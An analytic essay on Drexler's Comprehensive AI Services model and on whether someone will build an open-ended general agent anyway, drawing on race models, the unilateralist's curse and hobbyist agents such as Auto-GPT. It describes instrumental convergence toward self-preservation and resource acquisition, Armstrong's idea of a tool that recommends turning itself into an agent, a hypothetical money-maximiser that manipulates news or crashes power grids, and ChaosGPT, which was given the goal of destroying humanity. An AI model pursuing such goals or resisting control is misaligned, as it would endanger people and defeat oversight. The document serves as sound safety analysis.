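# The objection that someone will build a general agent anyway in a world of AI services

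## What AI services are and what counts as a general agent

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how very capable artificial intelligence could develop and what form it could take. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. He argues that many AI systems, each doing a limited job on request, could together do anything a single all-purpose AI could do, with less danger. The best-known objection is that this makes little difference, because some company, government or curious individual will build the all-purpose AI anyway.

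Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, credited Drexler in *Import AI 441* (2026) with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services rather than as one independent agent. The objection is about what happens after that. Judging it requires knowing what Drexler meant by a service and what would count as a general agent.

### The single mind that Drexler rejected

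In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine would design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* examined what could go wrong if the result were an agent with its own goals. Writers in this tradition usually model the machine as a rational agent, one that ranks possible outcomes and picks the actions it expects to lead to the best one.

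Drexler objects that the rational agent began as an idealised human decision maker. Theorists removed human values and limits but still gave it the role that a mind has in a person. As a result, people assume without noticing that an advanced AI will exist as an individual, learn from its own experience, develop by changing itself, run continuously and pursue goals in the world. Animals do all of these things, but software need not, because developers can pool the experience of a million copies, build a replacement elsewhere and shut a program down when its job is over.

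He puts most weight on the difference between learning and competence. We call a child intelligent for learning fast and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, we would still call the expert intelligent. Machine learning routinely separates the two, since a training process produces a system and the released version can stay fixed. A system can therefore be superintelligent-level, meaning far better than the best humans at its task, without learning anything as it works.

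In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler summarized the idea in the slogan that AI is "a resource, not a thing". *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, treats the rejection of anthropomorphism as a cornerstone of his thinking. One reader, in the LessWrong discussion *how and why to read drexler on ai*, called the slogan "Ryle-inspired pseudo-philosophy", after Gilbert Ryle, a philosopher who denied that the mind is a kind of thing. The reader could not see how the slogan supported the claim that superintelligent systems need not be agents. This complaint about the slogan seems fair, because calling AI a resource leaves open what people will make out of it. Drexler's 2019 argument is stronger. Traits that occur together in animals can be separated in software, so AI systems need not combine them, though this doesn't settle whether anyone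 will choose to combine them.

### Services, and the service of making services

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk that shares the report's title, he adds the limits that matter for safety, saying that the system does what someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". An AI service is therefore an AI system that performs a task with a definite end point, within a budget and a deadline. Some uses of intelligence fall outside this definition. For example, a system might act with no client, and Drexler grants that it then makes more sense to talk about its goals.

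Drexler argues that a collection of AI services can have general intelligence even if each service is limited, because general intelligence is the ability to gain new abilities, and building a new ability is itself a task that services can perform. Suppose a hospital wants a system to schedule its operating theatres and none exists. One service asks the staff questions to work out what they need. Others propose designs, build and train candidate systems, and look for faults in them. Another tests the chosen system, monitors it for failures after release, and reports them so that the system can be upgraded. The hospital gets a new service without any single service having to be good at everything or alter itself.

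Drexler also pictures every possible task as a point on a floor and every service as a tile that covers some of the points. A task that lands in a gap goes to a second layer of tiles, the services that train new services, which are slower and more expensive to use the first time. Below that is a third layer of broader AI research services. Together the tiles cover every task, though no single tile does. This is why Drexler says that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

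He applies the same reasoning to AI research. He assumes that AI will eventually automate all human tasks, so it will also automate the parts of AI research that people still do. Each improvement speeds up the next, and the result resembles Good's explosion without any one system improving itself. The argument is valid, but it depends on that assumption, and it leaves open whether many separate parts would work together as well as one system that learned the whole job.

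### Five features of a general agent

AI services can include agents. In the 2018 talk, Drexler said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals and if it plans and interacts with the world. By that test, many useful services are agents. He deliberately chose a hard example, a military system that executes tactics at machine speed and draws up strategic plans. Its parts would include agents with bounded tasks, while the planning services at the top would offer commanders a choice of options with different trade-offs. In this model, the development process produces agents but does not need one of them to run it.

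He warns against something much more specific, which he calls an "AGI agent". An AGI agent, or simply a general agent, is one system with general abilities that pursues open-ended goals over long periods on its own initiative. In its classic form, it also rewrites itself. A system can have each of these five features to a greater or lesser degree.

Breadth of ability concerns what a system can do rather than what it knows. A system with broad abilities could drive, negotiate, prove theorems and write software. A general ability to learn does not guarantee this breadth, because time, data and computing power limit what any system has learned.

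An open-ended goal has no point at which the work is finished, or no limit on the resources a system may use to do it better. Such a goal can be narrow in subject. Around 1990 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who chaired Drexler's doctoral committee, remarked to him that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A game of chess ends, so a time limit alone does not remove the problem. Bostrom generalised the point as instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent with any of a wide range of final goals has reason to preserve itself, keep its goals intact, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. Drexler accepts this but argues that these subgoals are useful for goals of indefinite scope and duration, whereas a system with one sentence to translate gains nothing by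 continuing to run afterwards.

A system's horizon is the time over which it plans and works. A system with a bounded goal can have a long horizon, such as one that supervises the construction of a bridge for six years and then stops. The length still matters, because a longer horizon gives a subgoal such as gathering resources more time to become worth the effort.

Nearly every useful system chooses some of its own steps without being asked, so this alone doesn't make a system a general agent. A general agent also chooses its next job, whereas a service starts when a client calls on it.

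Drexler thinks engineers have least need of the last feature, self-modification. He expects the deployed system to stay fixed while its makers gather data from many copies and a separate process builds and tests the next version. Whether an arrangement counts as self-modification can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Drexler notes that the label fits if new code automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to treat the process as internal.

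### Four test cases

The table applies the five features to four systems.

| Feature | Superhuman translator | Self-driving car | Coding assistant working for hours on one instruction | System told to maximise a company's share value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of ability | Vast knowledge, one kind of output | Narrow | Wide, because software does many jobs | Wide, or able to buy breadth |
| Open-ended goal | No | No | Depends on the instruction | Yes |
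| Long horizon | No | One trip | Hours | No end date |
| Acts without being asked | No | Chooses steps, not trips | Chooses steps, not jobs | Yes |
| Changes itself | No | No, the maker updates it | Not by default | Unstated, but it would have a motive |

Drexler's favourite example of a superintelligent system that is not an agent is a translator. Translating a chemistry book well takes knowledge of chemistry, and translating a novel well takes an understanding of human motives, so the ideal translator would draw on knowledge of nearly everything. Yet it would still be a function that turns one string of characters into another. It is easy to classify such a system as a non-agent, but harder to know that one has really built it. Drexler expects that developers who optimise for both quality and efficiency will get a system that spends its computation on translation alone. This forecast about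 what training produces is plausible for a system that handles a page at a time, but calling a system a service only describes its job and doesn't establish what it computes internally.

A self-driving car is an agent by Drexler's working test, since it perceives, plans and acts among people. It is not a general agent, because its goal ends when it reaches its destination. Individual cars also don't improve themselves. Drexler cites Tesla as a firm that pools its fleet's experience and updates the cars centrally, at a time when it was building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete with cars updated this way.

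It is uncertain whether the coding assistant counts as a general agent. Drexler wrote before such assistants existed, so we have to extend his definitions to cover them. The assistant receives one instruction and then makes hundreds of choices that nobody reviews as they happen. It pursues a goal, plans and acts, so it is an agent. Whether its goal is bounded depends on the wording. "Make this program run in under two seconds" has a finishing point, but "make this program as fast as possible" has none unless somebody also sets a budget. Its breadth is hard to measure too, because a system that writes good software can write the tools it lacks, including other AI systems, and so comes close to being the service that makes services. If it works on the program that runs it, it also has the fifth feature. A user can make its goal open-ended without changing the assistant, by writing a short script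 that restarts it after each job and tells it to find something else to improve.

The fourth system is the closest to a general agent. Share value has no ceiling and the order has no expiry date, so a system free to act on it would have to decide for itself what to do each day. Drexler treats similar systems as truly dangerous. One learns by trial and error, has access to the internet, and is told to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. He points out that it could profit from a bet on falling prices by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. It is still unclear whether such a system would be a general agent, because it might have little breadth of its own and get the rest from other AI services online. And if the fourth system could only advise, drafting plans for a board of directors to choose from, the same instruction would describe a service.

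### The missing bright line

Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, and describes the general agent as a possible branch off the path that leads to comprehensive services. He makes the same point about groups of interacting services, which may together come to behave like an agent that nobody designed, even if each service is harmless and bounded. His remedy is research into how to design stable and transparent systems and into what unintended agent-like behaviour looks like when it emerges.

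The translator and the share-value maximiser are still very different, but with no sharp line between services and general agents, there is no point at which a builder must decide to build a general agent. A firm might let its coding assistant run for a week instead of an afternoon, then give it a memory that lasts from one job to the next, then let it propose the next job, and then stop checking the proposals because they are nearly always sensible. Each step is a modest improvement to the product, but by the end the firm has a system with most of the five features, without anyone having decided to build a general agent.

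Whether someone will build a general agent depends on the definition. If a general agent must have all five features in full, building one is a distinct project that somebody has to want, and Drexler can ask what they would want it for. If it only has to pursue goals, plan and act in the world, then people had built such agents before his report came out, and the objection is true but does not threaten his position. The objection has force when it concerns systems in between, which have enough breadth to do damage, an open-ended goal and the initiative to pursue it, whether or not they rewrite themselves.

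Drexler's own thesis has the same difficulty. Because he counts agents for hire among the services, he can say that anyone who expects a general agent to offer something more has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. On those terms, a defender can reclassify any successful agent as a service and a critic can call any long-running service an agent, without either settling anything. Drexler still expects that a general agent will probably come unless people actively prevent it, and the objection builds on that expectation.

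## The objection step by step, and how few builders it needs

People argued over a form of this objection before anyone spoke of AI services. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that a powerful AI would act on its own. He suggested "tool AI" instead, which would work like a route planner, finding the best options and showing them to a person, who would decide what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that this would remove less of the danger than it seemed to. A program that recommends plans for a hard problem has to search an enormous number of them, predict where each one leads and choose a few to display. People who could not have found a plan themselves are also poorly placed to see what is wrong with it.

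Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a tool would be safe. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked in a short post, *Tools want to become agents*, whether it would remain a tool. If someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the money, energy and influence they have, their resources also include the tool itself, which is clever and may be able to improve itself. Armstrong argued that for almost any goal, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal." Even a plan that doesn't say this outright might have the same result as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool so often and follow it so faithfully that in practice it is in control.

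One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite job and then stop has no reason to create something that carries on. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be one that turns the tool into an agent. The answer seems right, but a person still has to accept the plan, so the argument gives users a reason to build agents without showing that tools turn into agents by themselves. Armstrong also conceded that his case was a toy one and that it was unclear how far it applied to real systems. Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from repeatedly making a tool slightly more of an agent when each change "seems like a good idea at the time". This worry doesn't depend on what the tool computes, and it applies to the firm that keeps extending its coding assistant.

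In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander applied the argument to AI services in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report. He wrote of general agents that Drexler "assumes someone will build one eventually, if only for the lulz", meaning for fun. Drexler's own reasons were scientific curiosity and a widespread desire to realise the dream of AGI. Alexander explained that Drexler hopes strong services will exist by then and will help people contain the agent, and he did not offer the point as a refutation.

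Alexander pictured a planning system that learns from past attempts to make paperclips and gives its plans to a person, who then makes paperclips 10% more effectively. He thought an agent free to invent and carry out its own strategies might do far better, and that this difference would eventually create pressure to build one. He noted that Drexler disagrees and admitted he did not understand why. He also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services for some jobs, in which case designers might build one without realising it.

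### Four premises and three conclusions

Set out in order, the objection has four premises.

1. Strong AI services make a general agent easier to build.
2. At least one actor who is able to build a general agent wants one.
3. The restraint of everyone else does not stop that actor.
4. One general agent, or a few, can undo the safety that services gave the rest of the world.

People draw three conclusions of very different strength from these premises. The weakest is that a general agent will exist somewhere. This follows from the second and third premises. The first isn't strictly needed, because someone might build a general agent without help from services.

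A stronger conclusion is that general agents will displace services and take over the world's advanced work. A willing builder, such as a hobbyist who makes a general agent for fun, is not enough to bring this about. The agent would also have to do the work better or more cheaply than services do, so that other people felt they had to copy it.

The strongest conclusion is that a general agent will cause a catastrophe. This requires the fourth premise, but it doesn't require agents to displace services. A single agent could be enough in a world that otherwise ran entirely on services, if nothing in that world could contain it. Getting from "someone will build one" to "so services won't keep us safe" requires an extra, disputed premise that is easy to overlook.

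The table sets each premise beside Drexler's position in 2019 and the reply that his defenders can make.

| Premise | Drexler's position | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Services make a general agent easier to build | Accepts it | None |
| Someone who is able to build one wants one | Accepts it for the curious, denies that firms and armies need one | A general agent would bring no advantage |
| Other people's restraint does not stop the builder | Expects a general agent unless someone actively prevents it | The plan already takes coordinated restraint as given |
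| One or a few agents undo the safety of the rest | Denies it for a world that has prepared | Services could defend against a general agent |

### What Drexler concedes

Drexler makes his main concessions in the same part of his report where he argues that general agents "offer no compelling value". He considers two reasons people think AGI is unavoidable: self-improving AI will almost inevitably turn into an agent, and agents would be so uniquely valuable that nobody could resist making them. He answers both by pointing to the service of making new services.

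That answer does not deal with someone who simply wants a general agent. Drexler recognises this at the end of the same discussion, where he writes that comprehensive services "would lower barriers to the development of AGI". Because so many people want to build AGI, he thinks it seems likely that someone will do so "unless actively prevented".

Drexler could hardly have denied the first premise, since services that cover every task also cover building a general agent. He says his model extends to dangerous services, "including the service of building unaligned AGI agents". He also accepts that, without proper direction or constraint, such agents could pose catastrophic or even existential risks. Alexander's summary makes the premise look weaker than it is. He describes each service as solving certain research problems, with human researchers still needed to combine the results, and calls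 full automation of AI research "a weird idiosyncratic project". Since Drexler expects AI to automate that work too, a builder on his account would need less skill than Alexander's summary implies.

Drexler classes the remaining danger as bad-actor risk, a category in which he includes the risks of the classic general agent. He writes that without systemic constraints, advanced AI technology will let people make systems that are "radically unsafe or serve abhorrent purposes". He reasons that if safety need not slow development much, only someone reckless or hostile would develop AI unsafely. This makes the builder look like a criminal whom the authorities have to catch. The label less clearly fits a company under pressure from a rival, or a scientist who sincerely believes the agent would do good. Drexler lists possible incentives to pursue other paths, and to break safety guidelines, among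 the topics that still need study.

### Who would want one

Drexler treats profit as a motive for services, since customers pay for results, such as a car that drives or a patient who recovers, and do not care what kind of system produces them. But he also mentions "the possibility (or likelihood)" that people will build money-maximisers, which he says presents "particularly difficult problems". A commenter on Alexander's review guessed that finance would get there first. Trading firms already used programs that keep learning while they run, and a program that trades at scale has to account for its own effect on the market, which is a step towards modelling itself. Another commenter replied that a market model is a long way from the understanding of people that an agent would need to do real harm. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and the AI researcher Richard Ngo's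 case for unified agents both address whether a general agent would earn more.

Drexler makes the same point about military rivalry. He says it does not in itself call for general agents, because what matters is whether a system can disarm an opponent. But in an arms race states also act on fear of what the other side may be doing. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that splitting uranium atoms might set off a chain reaction, and he kept it to himself. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. He later left the American project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. A government that fears a rival's general agent could likewise start building one without any evidence that it is better than a set of services.

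Drexler concedes that curiosity could lead someone to build a general agent. In an early discussion of tool AI, one participant predicted that people would build tools first, because they want tools, and agents later for more aesthetic reasons, "as pets or hoped-for equals". Such a builder doesn't need the agent to be useful, so the argument that it brings no advantage wouldn't dissuade them.

Ideology can make a builder feel obliged to act. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. They knew this might help other countries build one, but thought that nuclear secrecy was driving the Cold War and that ending the secrecy mattered more. Someone could similarly feel obliged to build a general agent. Drexler himself says that some possible AGI systems would be moral persons, and someone who agreed might think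 it wrong to prevent them from existing.

Malice may be a weak reason to build a general agent, though it is probably the motive people find easiest to imagine. Drexler accepts that AI services could empower bad actors directly. Anyone who wants to rob a bank or shut down a power station would do better with a bounded service that carries out the attack and then stops. A general agent would be harder to control and might turn on its maker, so it would mainly appeal to the rare attacker who doesn't care what happens afterwards.

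Builders with these motives have different budgets. Companies and governments have the most money, but they would build a general agent only if they believed it was worth paying for, so the reply that it brings no advantage could rule them out. Curious and ideological builders would remain, but most of them could afford to build one only after it became cheap.

### Hobbyists and self-running agents

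Outsiders began trying to make agents almost as soon as they had access to capable language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage. In June 2020 OpenAI let selected developers use its model GPT-3 from their own software. Gwern Branwen later said it took a few weeks for someone to connect the model to a computer's command line and try to make it run by itself.

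In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that fed the model's output back to it as the next instruction. The program also gave the model web search and a place to store files, so that a user could type in a goal and leave it running. Thousands of people tried it. Within weeks, an anonymous user set up a copy named ChaosGPT with goals that included destroying humanity. ChaosGPT searched for information about powerful bombs and posted on Twitter, but it achieved nothing.

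Auto-GPT often got stuck in loops. Sceptics pointed out that language models had become knowledgeable long before they could pursue a goal well unaided, and that people who warned that tools would become agents had not predicted this gap. That is a fair criticism of the idea that intelligence brings agency with it, but a poor reason to expect the gap to last, because people kept trying to close it. In late 2025 the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released an open-source agent, later renamed OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer and became very popular in early 2026. A timer wakes it at intervals to check for anything to do, which gives it a little of the initiative that separates a general agent from a service.

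These projects are good evidence that someone who can build an agent will want to. Nobody had to find a commercial advantage first, and ChaosGPT's owner seems to have wanted an agent for roughly the reason Alexander gave as a joke. The projects are weak evidence about catastrophe, since none could do much that its underlying model could not.

They also show that "able to build one" can mean able to train a model or able to write software around an existing one. Richards and Steinberger wrote software around models that other people had trained at great expense. Drexler expected that access to large-scale computing would be critical for competitive AI development, so only a few organisations would be able to train the strongest systems. Far more people can put an existing model in a loop. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for dangerous uses and cut off the user.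 If it publishes the model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the number of possible builders rises sharply.

### The arithmetic of many builders

Much of the objection's force comes from a simple calculation. Suppose *n* actors can build a general agent, and each does so with probability *p*. If they decide independently, the chance that they all refrain is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one builds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

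| Actors able to build | Each has a 1% chance of building | Each has a 0.5% chance of building |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% |

These probabilities are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how willing the possible builders are. With 100 actors, halving each one's willingness still leaves a 39% chance that someone builds a general agent. For 100 actors to pose the same risk as ten at the original willingness, each would have to be about a tenth as willing, at roughly 0.1%.

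Adding years has the same effect as adding actors. If the 1% is a chance per year, ten actors over ten years have as many opportunities as 100 actors in one year, and the chance that at least one builds a general agent is again 63%. The first premise of the objection matters here because services that make a general agent easier to build increase *n*, and probably *p* too, since people are more likely to do something easy.

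The calculation assumes that actors decide independently, but real decisions influence one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that general agents turn out to be attractive. If they do, each actor has a 10% chance of building one, and if they don't, nobody does. Each actor's overall chance is still 1%. But the chance that at least one of 100 actors builds one is now only about 10%, and adding more actors hardly changes it, because there is a 90% chance that nobody wants to build one.

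When developers' choices are linked in this way, it is less likely that anyone builds a general agent, but more likely that many do. In the example, the average number of builders is still one, but ten build in one case out of ten and none build in the others. This is bad for anyone who hopes to contain a single stray agent. AI developers share published results, suppliers and ideas about what is worth trying, so their choices are probably far from independent.

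The calculation also changes when few actors are able to build. If only three companies could do it and each had a 1% chance, the total would be about 3%, and the three could conceivably agree not to build. But a small number is reassuring only if the companies' reasons for building are weak. Three companies with a 30% chance each give a total of 66%, slightly more than the total for 100 actors at 1% each.

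### Builders who mean well

The calculation does not include a reason for the actors to differ. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a harmful project can be likely to go ahead even if everyone involved is careful and wants only the common good. They consider a group in which any member can start a project that affects everybody, and each member goes ahead if they estimate that the project would do more good than harm. If the project is really harmful, most members may see this, but the most optimistic member in effect decides. The larger the group, the more mistaken its most optimistic member is likely to be.

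The idea comes from auctions. When several bidders estimate the value of the same oil field, the one with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is probably too high. Economists call this the winner's curse.

In their model, the project has a true value *V*, and each of *N* actors sees *V* plus a random error. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is below *x*. A single actor then recognizes a harmful project as harmful with probability *F*(−*V*), and the chance that at least one actor misjudges it is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. This is the earlier formula, with *p* now standing for the chance of an honest mistake.

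Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the project's true value is one standard deviation below zero, so it is clearly but not extremely harmful. Each actor then has about a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten.

Their examples include Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859 and thought that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

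Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that if nine equally informed colleagues have declined to go ahead, the tenth should treat their refusal as evidence of having made a mistake. They also recommend sharing information, voting, or deferring to existing laws and customs. In one version of their model, four actors get the best results if each acts only when the project looks at least one standard deviation better than neutral. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

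A similar pause would be harder for general agents, because possible builders may not know of one another and some would not belong to any profession that could set rules. Bostrom and colleagues also observe that deferring to national laws can recreate the problem among countries, since the country most optimistic about a project is the most likely to permit it. These difficulties are one reason to take seriously Ngo's doubts about whether coordination on AI is realistic.

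Three of the model's assumptions fit general agents imperfectly. First, Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors are independent, but AI developers read the same papers and could all be wrong in the same direction. Second, they assume that the project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out, but a careful laboratory's agent might be much safer than a careless one's. Third, they leave out self-interest, which probably makes the real situation worse than the model, because a builder who stands to become rich has a reason to believe the optimistic estimate. The model also applies only if a general agent would be harmful. If it would be beneficial, the one person willing to build it does everyone a service, and they accept that many mavericks in history have done so. The problem is harder in practice because a builder who ignores everyone's warnings can easily see himself as one of those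 mavericks.

### The apocalyptic residual

Some possible builders do not mean well. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but in any large population some would, out of ideological hatred, revenge or delusion, as part of an extortion plot, or just to see what would happen. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and cannot be deterred. In a world of 8 billion people, that would be more than 8,000.

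The dangerous people are those who both want to cause destruction and are able to. While a technology is expensive and difficult, there may be no such people. Bostrom notes that a handful of nuclear-armed leaders is no great worry if only one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear strike would choose to. The risk from so few people depends on whether ordinary motives, such as fear of being attacked first, push them towards launching. As a technology becomes easy to use, the strange motives of rare people matter more.

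As long as building a dangerous general agent takes the computing budget of a very large company, the motives to study are profit and rivalry, and we can leave aside hobbyists and fanatics. Once someone can assemble one from published parts on ordinary hardware, we have to count hobbyists and fanatics too, and there are far more of them than there are large companies. Bostrom makes a related point about new biological techniques. At first, only specialists in a few laboratories may be able to use them, so screening those staff more closely could reduce the risk for some years and give people time to prepare other protections.

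Bostrom doubts that changing people's attitudes would help much once everyone has access to a technology that could devastate civilisation. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who would use it destructively, would cut the risk by only about 5% or 10%. He reasons that we don't know how much damage each of them could do, so devastating civilisation might take one person or thousands. Halving their number helps only if the number required falls between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is roughly a third of an order of magnitude, so if the range spans three to six orders of magnitude and each is about equally likely, the chance of that is between 5% and 10%.

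Halving *p* in the earlier table reduced the risk for 100 actors from 63% to 39%, a much larger benefit. The results differ because in the table one builder is enough and the number of actors is known, while Bostrom allows for deep uncertainty about how many attackers a disaster would take.

Bostrom's argument carries over to general agents only if an individual could use one to do enormous damage. That depends on the defences available, and Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, and the AI researcher Rohin Shah have debated whether AI services would provide enough of them. His imaginary bomb is also a poor analogy in one respect, because he stipulates that it always works, whereas a general agent would have to outwit opponents.

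### Builders in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains how competition alone could create the danger, even if no builder is more reckless than the others. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random from between zero and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

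Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. Suppose all the teams have the same safety level *s*, and one cuts its safety by a small amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But there is a 1/*n* chance that it would have won anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by the same amount. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

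With the importance of capability (μ) and the enmity between teams (*e*) both set to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance with five teams drops to 60%, and two teams are completely safe because neither gains enough from winning to justify the risk. If μ is 4 and enmity is 1, the chance with five teams is 20%, because cutting corners no longer helps a team much.

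All the teams reason in the same way here, and adding more makes the outcome worse because each team probably won't win anyway and so has less to lose by cutting corners. In the earlier arithmetic, a larger group was worse because it was more likely to contain an unusually willing member.

The risk also usually rises when teams know more about each other. With two teams and the first set of values, it rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's capabilities. More teams generally mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

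Their model starts with teams already in the race, so it cannot show that anyone would choose a general agent over services. It does suggest that rivalry alone could give sensible people a reason to build quickly and carelessly, which makes catastrophe more likely if they do choose to build one. It also assumes that the first powerful AI gives its makers an enormous advantage and that their precautions determine the outcome for everyone. Drexler instead expects the first general agent to appear in a world that already has services of comparable strength, where being first would be worth much less. If he is right, there is less reason to rush towards a general agent, but companies that sell services could still race one another, and a company that cuts its testing to keep up is less likely to notice that one of its products has started to behave like an agent.

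## Would a general agent do better than a set of services?

Drexler argues that companies and governments, the richest potential builders, would have no practical reason to build a general agent once they could buy services that do the same work. The main criticism of this argument comes from Shah, Ngo and the essayist Gwern Branwen.

### Drexler's case against the general agent

According to Drexler, buyers care about the scope, quality and reliability of an AI system's work, and about the time, money and effort needed to get it. To be worth building, a general agent would have to beat a set of services on at least one of these. It can't beat them on scope, because the services include one that makes new services.

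Drexler also doubts that a general agent would be cheaper. It would need all the machinery that the services need, including the systems that design, train and test new abilities. The classic model puts all of this into one self-modifying program, and he finds the rewards of that "difficult to see". Nobody knows how to build such a program, and writers who describe one usually assume an unexplained breakthrough in machine learning. Engineers can develop services step by step with the methods they already use. The agent's goals would also be harder to get right. A translation service only has to translate, but an all-purpose agent's goals would have to motivate every useful task and no harmful ones.

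Shah told Drexler that he still expected the agent to be more efficient. Drexler answered that this common intuition comes from an "illusion of simplicity". Drawing one box and labelling it "agent" hides the mechanism inside without removing any of it. If a critic may assume a breakthrough that gives the agent fluid, general ability, a defender of services may assume the same breakthrough for them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the agent is simpler because its description is shorter, but it doesn't answer Shah's claim that parts trained together work better than the same parts trained separately.

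Another advantage of services, in Drexler's view, is that engineers can test each component separately, ask several independent systems for competing designs, and use others to look for faults. Some writers on the classic agent expect very capable agents with the same knowledge and goals to reason alike, which would make a second agent a poor check on the first. Independent checks make products more reliable, and buyers pay for reliability, so a services company could profit from the same practices that make its systems safer.

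The claim about scope is true by definition, because comprehensive services cover every task. The dispute is therefore about quality and cost, especially what is lost when engineers divide a job into parts.

### One trained system or many parts

Shah thought the history of machine learning favoured integrated systems. Engineers working on computer vision once wrote separate programs to find edges in a picture, group them into shapes and match the shapes to objects. Networks trained to go directly from the picture to its label did better. Shah saw the same change in language processing and thought it was starting in robotics. He agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured systems work sooner and need less computing power. For any particular task, though, he expected integrated systems to replace them gradually as data, computing power and model size grew.

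Drexler accepts that end-to-end training had produced startling results, but asks what it would mean to train one system this way on everything. Training needs an input, an output and a measure of success, and these differ for witty conversation, driving and AI research. Researchers at the time had trouble training one system on several Atari video games, partly because scores in different games were not comparable. He therefore expects end-to-end training to produce components that engineers would combine. For example, a system trained only on roads would seldom see a child chase a ball, which is common on playgrounds. He concludes that a self-driving car would do better with a separate model of human behaviour, learned in many settings, which other systems could use too.

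This example shows that knowledge from outside a task can improve performance on it, but that knowledge doesn't have to sit in a separate component. Developers could instead train a single model on roads, playgrounds and much else. The large language models that followed got their breadth from this kind of training, so Drexler's expectation of many separately trained competencies looks less plausible now than it did in 2019.

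In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo explains why dividing a job among services might be a disadvantage, using the essay itself as an example. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another service that wrote the prose. He also points out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of their work. If many services need the same faculties, it would be more efficient to build them once, in one system. And if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as a person, nobody would have to train a new service for each one.

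In Drexler's model, each service does a known job and people can see what passes between services. Ngo also thinks that people aren't clever enough to find the best way to divide up thinking, and that systems that learn their own divisions will outperform those whose parts people specify. He doesn't object to modules as such. The lobes of the brain are modules, but none of them performs a specific task that an outsider could describe and check. Calling each lobe a service wouldn't make the whole brain any less dangerous than other minds.

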